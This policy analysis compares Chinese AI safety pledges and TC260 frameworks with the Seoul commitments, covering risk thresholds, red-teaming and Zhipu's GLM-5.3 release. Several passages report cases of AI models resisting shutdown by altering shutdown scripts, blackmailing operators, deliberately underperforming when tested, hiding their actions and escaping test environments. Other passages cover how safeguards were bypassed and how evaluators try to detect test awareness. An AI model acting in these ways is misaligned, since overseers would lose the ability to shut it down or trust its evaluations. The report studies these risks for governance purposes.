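The Alliance pledge leaves out weapons and cyberattacks, though a Chinese standards body had already identified both as AI risks. TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, published the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024, three months before the companies signed the pledge. The framework warns that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to design, synthesise, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. As a specific remedy, it says developers should keep sensitive data on these weapons out of the training material. It also covers automated cyberattacks, discrimination, and threats to "ideological security", a term for the Communist Party's control over political ideas. It raises the possibility that AI will acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try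 to seize control from humans.

A second version of the framework followed in September 2025. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, count nearly thirty risks in it. They say its discussion of weapons may be the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that AI models absorb dangerous knowledge in ordinary training. The framework warns that terrorists could obtain this knowledge through models that look up documents, and that criminals could turn open-source models into malicious ones. It suggests guarding against loss of control with circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered the discussion of extreme risks one of the most important updates.

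TC260 released the third version of its framework on 14 September 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) notes that research institutes and companies helped write it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The framework goes well beyond both sets of company promises. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) has an entry on models whose behaviour departs from what their developers expect (行为偏离预期). Such a model may take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, get around safety measures, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

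A box beside the entry gives cases from industry reports. Some models altered or disabled the shutdown script and kept working after a user told them to shut down. Others noticed they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or hid what they had done, to get a more favourable result. Some broke out of their test environment into real outside systems to raise their scores. The committee concludes that such behaviour casts doubt on whether people can interrupt an AI system and whether safety tests measure anything real.

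The third version treats cyberattacks in similar detail. Attackers can now use ordinary language to have AI carry out a complex operation, while defences built on fixed rules fall behind. It separately describes an agent that, while pursuing a legitimate task, decides on its own to attack a system and does so. A promise to prevent misuse, like the one in the 2025 framework, does not obviously cover that case, because no person misused the agent.

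In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, says the third version of the safety framework is not mandatory for companies but serves as a benchmark that regulators may follow.

CAICT itself has written about these dangers at length. Its January 2026 report cites experiments by Palisade Research, an American group, in which OpenAI's o3 model refused to shut down in 7 of 100 tests despite instructions to allow shutdown. The report also cites a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, facing shutdown, tried to blackmail the people responsible in up to 84% of runs, and research on models that behave more safely when they detect a test than in normal use. The passage names only American models, but the research on test detection covered models with up to 671 billion parameters, the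 size of DeepSeek's R1.

An earlier risk ranking helps explain how CAICT can take these risks seriously and still leave them out of a pledge. According to AI Safety in China, a CAICT report proposed ranking risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. The report rated data leaks from chatbots in certain industries as medium priority, because they are likely but not very severe. Loss of control over a future self-aware AI was rated "medium-low", because it would be very severe but is unlikely in the near term, and the report recommended monitoring it over the long run.

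Official attention has since grown. In September 2026, AI Safety in China reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the combination of AI with biology as risks. That same month, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that warnings from Anthropic's researchers were drawing attention in China, where policymakers had been preparing for some of the same dangers.

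The next table brings the inventory together. The last column counts a harm if any version of TC260's framework includes it.

| Harm | Alliance 2024 | 2025 framework | Seoul | White House 2023 | TC260 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Leaks of private data | Yes | Yes | No | Privacy, as a research topic | Yes |
| Theft of model weights | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
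| Unlabelled AI-generated media | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bias and discrimination | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | "Uncontrollable elements" | No | No | Self-replication | Yes |
| Biological and chemical weapons | No | Perhaps, as a "high-risk scenario" | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear weapons | No | Perhaps, as a "high-risk scenario" | No | No | Yes |
| Cyberattacks with AI | No | Perhaps, as a "high-risk scenario" | No | Yes | Yes |
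| Deception by models | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Political content | No | No | No | No | Yes |

### Why the companies' promises are so much shorter

Political content is the easiest omission to explain. Sheehan and Singer find that control over politically sensitive material has been the main motive for China's binding AI rules, with privacy, discrimination and effects on jobs secondary. A company must already test its chatbot for forbidden political content before launch, so a voluntary promise to do so would add nothing. A promise to censor could also have done harm abroad, because the English preamble of the 2024 pledge presents self-discipline as a way to earn the trust of the global community.

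Existing binding rules do not explain the other gaps. The 2024 text includes privacy and discrimination even though the law already covered both, and it omits weapons even though the mandatory tests barely cover them.

A more convincing reading is that the pledge is meant for ordinary business customers. A bank or hospital buying an AI system worries about leaked files, corrupted data, insecure servers and wrong answers, which are the harms the Alliance text covers most fully. Many of the signers sell to such customers. In the month of the signing, CAICT published a report on managing AI risk and described its approach in the subtitle as practical and industry-oriented. In its 2026 report, CAICT claims that attention worldwide has moved from large-scale risks to those that hold back industry.

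Official testing has often had the same emphasis. ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, reports that CAICT's earlier safety benchmark included topics such as "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", but that the results published in May 2025 covered only hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up. As late as July 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) described a new state-led benchmark aimed at concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations.

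But the pledge leaves out other harms that worry business customers, such as attacks by hackers who use AI, which a power company has good reason to fear. It also doesn't mention hallucination by name, and covers it only under the general heading of reliability. CAICT's own tests found hallucinations in more than 10% of the output of language models and more than 30% for models that also handle images or other media.

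Perhaps the companies could agree only on something vague. The seventeen signers of the Alliance text include a face recognition company, a payments company and two telecoms operators, for which a clause on pathogens would mean very little. That would also explain why the harms on the White House list, which American companies had accepted in 2023, disappeared once the text had to suit companies from six countries.

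There are two problems with this. Commitment II already has a special rule for large models, so the drafters could have put weapons there without affecting the face recognition company. And 27 governments agreed on wording about chemical and biological weapons one day after the companies signed in Seoul. However, the governments promised to work on shared proposals, while the companies promised to hold back their own products in extreme cases. It is easier for a company to help describe a danger than to promise to prevent it. Alibaba and Huawei signed the Alliance pledge and also appear in the acknowledgements of TC260's second framework, which discusses weapons at length but requires nothing of either company.

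Singer gives a similar explanation for the lack of red lines in the Alliance text. After its crackdown on tech companies during the COVID years, the Chinese government wanted to show that it was embracing AI and not overregulating it, and firm limits could have looked too restrictive. The argument also applies to naming specific harms, because a company that has promised to test whether its model can help someone make bioweapons will face awkward questions if it finds that the model can and releases it anyway.

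The difficulty of measuring these risks may also have contributed to their omission. In its 2026 report, CAICT observes that companies using AI struggle to calculate the probability of events such as its use in biological or chemical weapons. That is a fair reason not to set a numerical limit, but a weak one for leaving the subject out, since the American companies in 2023 promised only to test for such risks, not to quantify them.

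The signers' focus on business customers and their reluctance to make promises that could later block a release explain most of the gaps in the 2024 pledge, but not why the references to bias and uncontrollable agents were deleted in July 2025. Both matter to business customers, the signers had already accepted the wording, and TC260 was about to give loss of control more space in its own framework. CAICT gave no reason for the deletions in its announcement.

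Lists of harms age quickly, which is a reasonable argument for leaving them out of a pledge. The White House list of 2023 included models that copy themselves but not models that deceive their evaluators, a problem that TC260 covered at length three years later. A general phrase such as "severe and novel threats" covers both. But a pledge can also refer to a list that somebody else keeps up to date, and TC260 has published a new version of its framework every September since 2024. The 2025 framework could have committed companies, in one sentence, to assess each risk in TC260's latest version, but it does not.

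## Setting risk limits and deciding whether to release a model

Once a company has chosen which harms to look for, it has to decide how much of each risk to accept and what to do when a model exceeds the limit. The Seoul commitments cover this in six paragraphs that a compliance officer could follow in order, while the Alliance commitments have only three sentences on it and don't address whether to release the model.

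### The Seoul procedure

Under paragraph I of the text from the UK and Republic of Korea governments, a company must assess a frontier model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The assessment covers what the model can do, the context in which people will use it, and how far the safeguards reduce the risks of foreseeable use and misuse.

Under Paragraph II, the company sets risk thresholds, explains how it arrived at them and gives specific examples of situations in which a model would pose an intolerable risk. It then checks whether a model has crossed a threshold and monitors how close it is to one. A threshold can be based on a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which the model operates. According to a note at the end of the text, it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold,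 so "unacceptable danger to society" would be too vague.

After planning its mitigations under paragraph III, the company decides under paragraph IV whether to proceed. It may continue developing and deploying the model only if it judges that the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place, would stay below the threshold. A risk exactly at the threshold is too high, because the paragraph applies to risks that "meet or exceed" it. If no mitigation can bring the risk below the threshold, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

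The promise not to develop a model goes further than a promise not to release it. A company that discovers an unmanageable capability halfway through training has to stop training, and can't keep the model for its own staff. The promise begins with the words "in the extreme", but a company would gain little by arguing that its case was serious but not extreme, because the commitment's previous sentence already bars it from proceeding with a residual risk at or above the threshold.

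Paragraph V requires companies to keep investing in better methods, including checks that mitigations still work. Paragraph VI requires them to assign roles, responsibilities and "sufficient resources", so a signer with excellent thresholds but too few testers would be in breach.

Paragraphs II and IV of the procedure do not fit together well. The words "unless adequately mitigated" in paragraph II suggest measuring the model before safeguards, while paragraph IV compares the same threshold with the risk after safeguards. That comparison fails if the threshold is a capability, such as being able to write a working attack on a bank's servers, because a model trained to refuse still has the capability. A company therefore needs one limit that triggers safeguards and another for judging whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI does something like this, according to the survey *Common Elements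 of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It does not deploy a model with a "High" capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. The capability limit is fairly concrete, but deciding whether the risks have been sufficiently minimized is a matter of judgement.

### The home government's part

The Seoul text defines a company's home government as the government of the country where it is headquartered, so Zhipu's home government is China's. Under Paragraph I, a company should consider results from outside evaluators, including its home government and bodies that government considers suitable. Paragraph II includes home governments among the "trusted actors" who should give input on the thresholds. Both provisions apply only "as appropriate", and neither gives a government a veto.

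Zhipu already deals with Chinese regulators before it launches a chatbot. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) describes an April 2025 national standard that covers 31 categories of risk and sets numerical pass marks for the required assessments. Zhipu could satisfy the wording of the Seoul commitments by using the results in its risk assessment, but it would learn little about severe risks, which these assessments barely cover.

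Chinese disaster planning is a more promising source. In February 2025, the government's National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Zhang and colleagues define an AI catastrophe as an event that could cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, which they say is consistent with the top tier of China's plan for natural disasters. Zhipu could use that tier to describe an intolerable outcome in terms the Chinese government already accepts. It would still have to work out which capabilities make such an outcome likely enough to matter.

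The UK government announced that 27 countries had agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, but China did not sign the agreement, so Zhipu could not rely on those thresholds.

### Baselines in the Alliance text

The first Alliance commitment, reproduced in English in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), commits signers to designating a leader responsible for AI safety and setting up specialised teams to assess risks. Signers also agree to define "realistic safety risk baselines", manage risk throughout development and deployment, and clearly outline how they identify and mitigate risks.

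| Step | Seoul, paragraphs I–VI | Alliance, Commitment I |
|---|---|---|
| Put people in charge | Assign roles and responsibilities | Designate a leader; set up specialised teams |
| Fund the work | "Sufficient resources" | Not mentioned |
| Assess and manage risk | Before deployment; before and during training as appropriate | Throughout development and deployment |
| Set a limit | Thresholds for severe risks | "Realistic" baselines |
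| Justify the limit | Explanation and specific examples | Not mentioned |
| Take outside advice on it | Trusted actors, including governments as appropriate | Not mentioned |
| Check the model against it | Required, including how close the model is | Not mentioned |
| Act when a model is over it | Proceed only if residual risk would stay below; otherwise stop | Not mentioned |

The Alliance text's organisational commitments are at least as demanding as the Seoul text's. It calls for one identifiable leader, and its duty to manage risk during development is not qualified by "as appropriate". It also applies to models well behind the frontier. The differences between the texts begin with the risk limit.

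In computer security, a "baseline" usually means a minimum set of protections, such as strong passwords and up-to-date software, rather than a limit on danger. A signer could adopt a baseline of this kind and meet every item without finding out how dangerous its model was. The Chinese term, 安全风险基线, includes the word for risk (风险), so it can also mean the most risk a company will accept. Which meaning applies is not clear from the commitment. Requiring the baseline to be "realistic" may be sensible, since staff soon learn to ignore a limit that no product can meet, but it also lets a company start with the model it wants to sell and set a baseline that the model already meets.

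The biggest omission, in the last row, is that Commitment I attaches no consequence to crossing a baseline, not even a duty to tell the designated leader. The promise to manage risk can fairly be read as requiring some response to a breach, but a warning in the user manual would be enough to meet that requirement.

### A worked example

Every number in this example is invented. A company that has signed both documents builds a model that counts as frontier AI. Its testers pose as criminals with little technical training and try 200 times to get the model to produce a working attack on a mock hospital network. The company has decided that a success rate of 10% or more is intolerable, and it uses this figure as both its Seoul threshold and its Alliance baseline.

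Without safeguards, 80 attempts succeed. The company trains the model to refuse such requests and adds a filter that screens what users type, which cuts the number to 24. It then adds a system that suspends suspicious accounts, which cuts the number to 16.

| Version tested | Successes in 200 attempts | Rate | Decision under the Seoul text | Decision under Commitment I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 80 | 40% | Add safeguards or stop | None required, though the company must manage the risk |
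| Refusal training and filter | 24 | 12% | Do not release | Release permitted |
| The same, plus account suspension | 16 | 8% | Release permitted | Release permitted |

The texts differ most clearly at 12%. The first safeguards have prevented 70% of the successful attacks, and under Commitment I the company can present this as evidence that its mitigation process works. The company has a leader, a team, a baseline and a documented procedure, and the commitment doesn't forbid it to release a model that is over the baseline. Under the Seoul text, the company must find another safeguard or give up the model, because the remaining risk is above the threshold regardless of how much the first safeguards reduced it.

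Even if the measured rate is 8%, the true rate could be above the 10% threshold, because a standard 95% confidence interval for 200 attempts runs from about 5% to 13%. For the whole interval to lie below 10%, no more than 11 attempts could succeed. The Seoul text does not specify how sure a company has to be that the true rate is below the threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the buffer between test results and thresholds among the points on which companies' safety frameworks vary.

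It also matters whether the 10% threshold applies to each attempt or to each attacker. If each attempt has an 8% chance of success and attempts are independent, a criminal who tries ten times has a 57% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.92¹⁰). The model would be under a per-attempt threshold but far over a per-attacker one. The company chooses which to use, and outsiders would know its choice only if it published an explanation.

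Publishing the weights would change the answer again, because the filter and the account system run on the company's servers and users can train the refusals away. NIST, the American standards institute, warned in its evaluation of Zhipu's GLM-5.2 that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards. The relevant rate is then closer to 40% than to 8%, so under the Seoul text the company could offer the model as an online service but could not publish it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends more cautious triggers for models whose developers plan to release the weights.

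### Red and yellow lines

The drafters of the Alliance text could have found a fuller idea of a risk limit in *Towards AI-45° Law*, a Chinese paper from the same month, December 2024. It proposed a "yellow line" as an early warning before a model reaches a "red line". A model below the yellow line would need only basic testing, while the developer of a model above it would need stricter safety measures. The proposal was meant to complement policies such as Anthropic's, which tie safeguards to a model's capabilities.

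Shanghai AI Lab, a founding member of CnAISDA, and Concordia AI turned the idea into a risk management framework in July 2025. The lab applied it the same month to 18 Chinese, American and European models. In Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a model in the green zone is fit for routine deployment with monitoring, and one in the yellow zone needs stronger mitigations and controlled deployment. If a model is in the red zone, the developer must suspend development, deployment or both until it has dealt with the risk, which is close to the requirement in Seoul paragraph IV.

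The framework sets its red lines by considering where a model operates, who might cause harm with it and what the model enables them to do. For example, one of the red lines for biology is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". Zhang and colleagues report that the framework pairs this line with two sets of test questions, WMDP-Bio on hazardous knowledge and LAB-Bench on laboratory work. This is more specific than anything in the Alliance text, but it doesn't specify how much lower the barriers have to be, or for whom. OpenAI's line for biology specifies novices with basic training, known threats, and help beyond what the tools of 2021 could offer.

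No model crossed a red line in July 2025. The results by risk area were:

| Risk area | Result for the 18 models |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | None crossed the yellow line |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | None crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow |
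| Biological and chemical risks | The lab could not rule out yellow for most |
| Collusion between AI agents | No zone, since one model's capability does not determine the risk |

A high score on exam questions about pathogens does not prove that a model would help anyone make one, and the lab wrote that it needed more detailed threat modelling before it could draw stronger conclusions. The yellow line for biological risk did not yet meet the Seoul requirement that a threshold be assessable.

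Only five of the 18 models were proprietary, so if most of the 18 were in the yellow zone for persuasion, some of those had weights that anyone could download. Their developers could no longer provide the "controlled deployment" that the zone calls for. The yellow rating also did not oblige them to do anything, because the framework is a template for companies to adopt and is not binding by itself.

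The lab updated its tests in February 2026. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 newer models in five of the areas, leaving out biology and chemistry as well as collusion. This time they included models from Zhipu, MiniMax and Tencent. In hacking exercises, the models quickly solved easy and moderately difficult tasks but consistently failed those that needed long planning or complex reverse engineering. Reasoning models had become much more persuasive. They also found that a model could become dishonest across unrelated subjects when only 1 to 5% of its training data was corrupt.

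The update focuses more on remedies. With one training method, a measure of how far persuasion shifted models' opinions fell by up to 62%, while safety reminders gave agents only superficial protection against picking up unsafe habits. As in the invented example, a 62% reduction does not by itself show whether a model has crossed a threshold. The 2025 overview table gave a zone for every test except the one for collusion, but the 2026 table has no column for zones. In August 2026 Concordia AI reported that multiple models had crossed a key threshold on its separate monitoring platform.

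Zhipu has since co-authored the open-weight framework by Tse and colleagues, which adopts the red and yellow lines from the second version of the Shanghai framework.

### Zhipu's decision on GLM-5.3

A few months earlier, Zhipu faced the kind of release decision that paragraph IV covers. On 14 August 2026 it announced that it would hold back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that selected security partners would get access in controlled environments. A Concordia AI researcher quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay.

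The delay resembles the Seoul procedure in that Zhipu noticed a dangerous capability, added safeguards and postponed a release. But the delay was fixed at two weeks, rather than lasting until the risk fell below a threshold. Zhipu's model card, *GLM-5.3*, gives test scores without a threshold or an estimate of residual risk, so readers can't tell what result would have led the company to keep the weights private. Zhipu also acknowledges in the card that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". On ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can build attacks on real vulnerabilities, the score rose from 24.4% for GLM-5.2 to 54.4% for GLM-5.3. Paragraph II calls for companies to monitor how close a model is to a threshold so that they are prepared for a jump like this.

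The delay applied only to the weights. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, customers could already use the model through a subscription or Zhipu's paid API. That is also deployment, and the Seoul text requires companies to judge residual risk before any deployment.

After the release, researchers at Anthropic used simple techniques to get past the safeguards in 64 to 100% of simulated attempts (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has a commercial interest in that finding, but Zhipu had already conceded that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

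If a critic called this a breach of the Seoul commitments, Zhipu could argue that GLM-5.3 does not meet their definition of frontier AI. Whether it "matches" the most advanced models depends on the test. GLM-5.3 had the best score on the model card for finding known vulnerabilities, but it was almost 24 percentage points behind the leader on ExploitBench. This defence would be awkward for Zhipu because it advertises the model as a rival to the best American ones.

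### Why the Alliance text has no red lines

The Alliance text borrows so much from the Seoul one that its drafters almost certainly knew about thresholds and left them out. Singer of the Carnegie Endowment suggests they omitted them because Beijing wanted growth and feared seeming to overregulate, but he does not cite anyone involved in the drafting.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that China increasingly treated AI as a driver of economic growth after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Officials have also let Chinese companies publish the weights of ever stronger models. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* concludes that Beijing did not regard the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk.

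The part about overregulation is less convincing. The Chinese government requires companies to register chatbots and pass a security assessment before launch, so it has no general objection to rules that can stop a product. Red lines were not taboo either, since Shanghai AI Lab published its own in July 2025. That same month, CAICT and other CnAISDA members issued a revision of the Alliance text that still had only "realistic" baselines. American companies, which also wanted to grow, had accepted thresholds in Seoul.

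The companies also had their own reason to prefer baselines, because a red line could block a release. Singer's account explains why a ministry's institute did not press them to accept more, but it probably fits December 2024 better than the present. According to DigiChina's *Forum*, Xi Jinping made his first known reference to loss of control over AI in a speech at the Shanghai AI conference in July 2026, though the contributors doubt that he meant what Western safety researchers mean by it. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* predicts that China may introduce graded rules for open-weight models.

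### Do thresholds bind more than baselines?

A Seoul signer also sets its own limit, decides how to test for it and judges whether a model has crossed it. This leaves companies free to write different policies. The December 2025 survey of common elements covered twelve policies, all from Seoul signers. Nine contained capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development, although the Seoul text calls for all three from every signer.

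Even where a threshold exists, its wording can weaken it. Meta's critical threshold applies to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so it may not apply if a rival has already published an equally dangerous model. OpenAI compares a model's help with biological and chemical threats to that of the tools available in 2021, so a rival's release does not change its threshold. For models below the critical threshold, Meta weighs risks against benefits, according to a passage quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

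A company can also change its threshold. In the invented example, it could respond to the 12% result by raising the threshold to 15%. The Seoul text allows a signer to change its approach, but the signer has to announce the change and give its reasons, so outsiders would see that the company had relaxed its limit just after a model failed to meet it. A company that relaxed an Alliance baseline would not have to tell anyone, because Commitment I does not require it to publish the baseline.

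The *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues for setting thresholds before development begins. Doing so lets developers, deployers and regulators prepare for a hazard and helps to hold them to account. The argument depends on the threshold being public. If a Seoul signer keeps its threshold private, that threshold restrains the company about as much as an Alliance baseline does, whatever the company has promised to do on reaching it.

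Legislators can require companies to follow risk limits that the companies set themselves. Under California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Zhang and colleagues recommend that Chinese regulators also require frontier developers to test for catastrophic risks and maintain policies with risk thresholds.

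## Testing models before release

A company has to test a model to know whether it exceeds the company's risk limit. Signers of both documents promise to red-team their models, the Seoul signers to search for severe threats and the Alliance signers mainly to check that a model is safe and reliable in ordinary work.

### The two testing clauses

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, published by the UK and Republic of Korea governments, list red-teaming first among eight best practices, and paragraphs I and IV add rules on timing and consequences. Commitment II of the China AI Industry Alliance pledge covers model testing.

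| Point | Seoul | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Company staff and outsiders | "Red-teaming experts", who could be either |
| When | Before deployment; before and during training as appropriate | Before a release or update |
| For what | "Severe and novel threats" | Performance, safety and reliability; in large models, above all understanding, reasoning and decision-making |
| In which settings | None named, but risk assessments consider foreseeable use and misuse | Fields "such as" industry, education, healthcare, finance and law |
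| After a failure | More safeguards or no release, if the risk reaches the company's threshold | Nothing specified |

The Seoul text is inconsistent about whether companies must use outside testers. It lists external red-teaming as a best practice without qualification. But under paragraph I, companies need to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate", and under paragraph VIII they explain how, "if at all", outsiders help assess risks. A company that used only its own staff would cite paragraph VIII in its defence. A critic would have the better argument, because a duty to explain what outsiders do doesn't cancel a separate promise to use them.

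The Alliance text is stricter about updates. Developers often change the model behind a chatbot, and on a literal reading Commitment II calls for expert testing each time. Seoul signers promise to assess risk "across the AI lifecycle", which covers updates only in general terms. But the Seoul text can also apply to a model that is still in training or used only by the company's own staff, while Commitment II applies only before a release or update.

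The word "novel" in the Seoul clause also affects how companies need to test. A fixed set of questions finds only the dangers its writers thought of, so a company that runs the same set on every model has not looked for novel threats. A program that helps an amateur make a nerve agent is a new danger, even though nerve agents are old. A signer would therefore have a weak argument for excluding it on the grounds that a threat must be both severe and novel to count.

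Neither text specifies a number of testers or hours of testing. The Seoul text does not designate any tests, although CAICT writes in its 2026 report that the signers promised to complete "designated tests" (指定测试) before release.

### Does the Alliance text promise red-teaming for severe threats?

In the Seoul text, companies promise to conduct red-teaming exercises to identify severe threats. In the Alliance text, the stated purpose of red-teaming is to improve performance, safety and reliability, and the words "severe" and "threat" do not appear in the English version. Singer nevertheless writes in his Carnegie article on the two documents that both contain promises to conduct red-teaming exercises "to identify severe threats".

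Singer's version has some merit. It is a one-sentence summary of two documents, and he acknowledges later in the article that they differ in scope and that red lines are central only to the Seoul text. Commitment II sets priorities for companies but does not stop them from testing for other things. Red teams also act as attackers, and a skilled one might well try to get a chatbot to give instructions for making a weapon.

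But these points only show that an Alliance signer may test for severe threats. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei have not promised to find out whether their models help people make weapons, although Singer's sentence would lead a reader to believe they had. Among the seventeen Alliance signers, only Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI have promised to red-team for severe threats, which they did by signing the Seoul text.

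### How CAICT tests models

Chinese regulation does not make up for the omission. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* cites an interview with Zhang Linghan, who directs an AI governance institute at the China University of Political Science and Law. According to the interview, Chinese rules on frontier AI do not require regular red-teaming and depend mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government. China has a national standard for generative AI services, which the American research centre CSET translated as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*. In its introduction, CSET doubts how far the stricter parts can be enforced, given fierce competition and the speed at which companies replace their models. Commitment II therefore adds something to Chinese law, even though it does not mention severe threats.

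The main shared tool for such tests is the AI Safety Benchmark, which CAICT runs through AIIA with more than 30 other organisations. It combines more than a million test items with over 20 attack methods, including prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in the text that a model reads. The items cover more than 30 types of safety problem under three headings: "bottom lines and red lines", data security, and social ethics. The red lines are legal limits, such as bans on certain content, and have little to do with the danger thresholds in the Seoul text.

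In 2025 CAICT redesigned the framework as version 2.0, with five dimensions: content, protection, application, scenario and frontier. Severe risks fall mostly under frontier.

CAICT's report explains how companies should run several kinds of test. In red-teaming, specialists act as attackers and try to extract private information, get around ethical rules or make the model produce forbidden content, including through long conversations and mixtures of text and images. To check for hallucination, testers compare the model's statements with a trusted source and its answer with what the user wrote.

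The report also describes methods for dealing with models that only pretend to comply. These methods, from Anthropic, Apollo Research, OpenAI and LASR Labs, include confusing a model about whether it is being tested and monitoring its written reasoning. Apollo, for example, proposes hiding a check for dangerous chemical or biological abilities inside a routine task. All of the examples come from outside China, so the passage shows that CAICT follows the research but not that any Alliance signer uses the methods.

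### What the published rounds found

CAICT published its first results in April 2024 and new ones every quarter after that, according to ChinAI's *Abandoned?*. *Abandoned?* also found that two other Chinese safety benchmarks had not been updated for more than a year. In the last quarter of 2024, around the time of the Alliance signing, CAICT tested seven language models and nine models that also handle images, including DeepSeek-VL-Chat. The tests measured how well the models resisted attacks such as prompt injection, but CAICT did not say which companies' models got which scores.

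ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* reports a later test of fifteen models in which hallucination rates varied widely but all exceeded 10%. Commitment II addresses this kind of reliability problem.

The most revealing round dates from July 2025 and dealt with models that write computer code. CAICT built more than 15,000 test items from real open-source software, covering nine programming languages and 13 methods of attack. It tested nine of Alibaba's Qwen models, four of Zhipu's GLM models and two from DeepSeek. ChinAI gives the ratings:

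| Rating | Models |
|---|---|
| Controllable risk | 1 |
| Low risk | 3 |
| Medium risk | 9 |
| High risk | 2 |

All three companies had signed the Alliance commitments seven months earlier. CAICT anonymised most of the results, so customers can't find out which two models it rated high risk. Only four models did better than "medium", and Alibaba had nine in the test, so at least five Qwen models must have been medium or high risk. We can't draw a similar conclusion about Zhipu or DeepSeek, because their models could all have been among the best four.

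ChinAI had earlier concluded from the hallucination results that the benchmark was shrinking, but withdrew that conclusion after finding the coding tests. It also highlighted two findings on reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. CAICT and Ant Group found sensitive content in 6% of the reasoning that DeepSeek's R1 produced. Another Chinese reasoning model, which CAICT does not name, gave harmful output three times as often when testers tried to provoke it.

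In its 2026 report, CAICT acknowledges that China has no authoritative, unified test system and that different institutions' results are hard to compare. It also finds that companies vary widely in their ability to test their own models, and that specialised tests for sensitive fields such as finance and medicine cover few situations. The signers had promised a year earlier to prioritise testing in several fields, including healthcare and finance. The report has chapters on finance, medicine, transport, energy and telecoms, but none on education or law.

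For 2026, CAICT invited companies to register for a first batch of evaluations in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publish results. The programme includes tests of coding models, AI smartphones and agents. Testing in batches is poorly suited to a promise to test before each release, because companies release models on their own schedules. Zhipu, for example, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 in August. A company could enter every batch and still release models between batches without any outside testing.

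### Which severe threats the benchmark reaches

| Threat | Place in the benchmark | Results in the rounds that ChinAI covered |
|---|---|---|
| Help with cyberattacks | Malicious requests to coding models | July 2025, mostly anonymous |
| Long attacks that a model carries out alone | None described | None |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Probably part of "misuse in dangerous domains" in version 2.0 | None |
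| Deception | Version 2.0 | None |
| Loss of control | "Appeal for power" in 2024; version 2.0 | April 2024 only |

On paper, version 2.0 covers most of the threats that would concern a Seoul signer, but the published results so far deal mainly with content, hallucination and code. The coding round covers only part of the cyber threat, because it tests how a model responds to malicious instructions. To judge the danger, testers also need to know how much of an attack the model could carry out, since a model that agrees to attack a network may be too weak to do it.

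### The American tests of GLM-5.2

Two government bodies have tested one of Zhipu's models, GLM-5.2. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested it after Zhipu published the weights on 16 June 2026. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the model and ran it on its own servers with Zhipu's recommended settings. CAISI first reproduced two of Zhipu's own test results to check the installation.

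It used two main tests of cyber ability. ExploitBench contains 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets a vulnerable copy of the program and the official fix, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. The score is the share of 16 levels of success that the model reaches across all 41 cases. CTF-Archive contains 285 difficult hacking puzzles.

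| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
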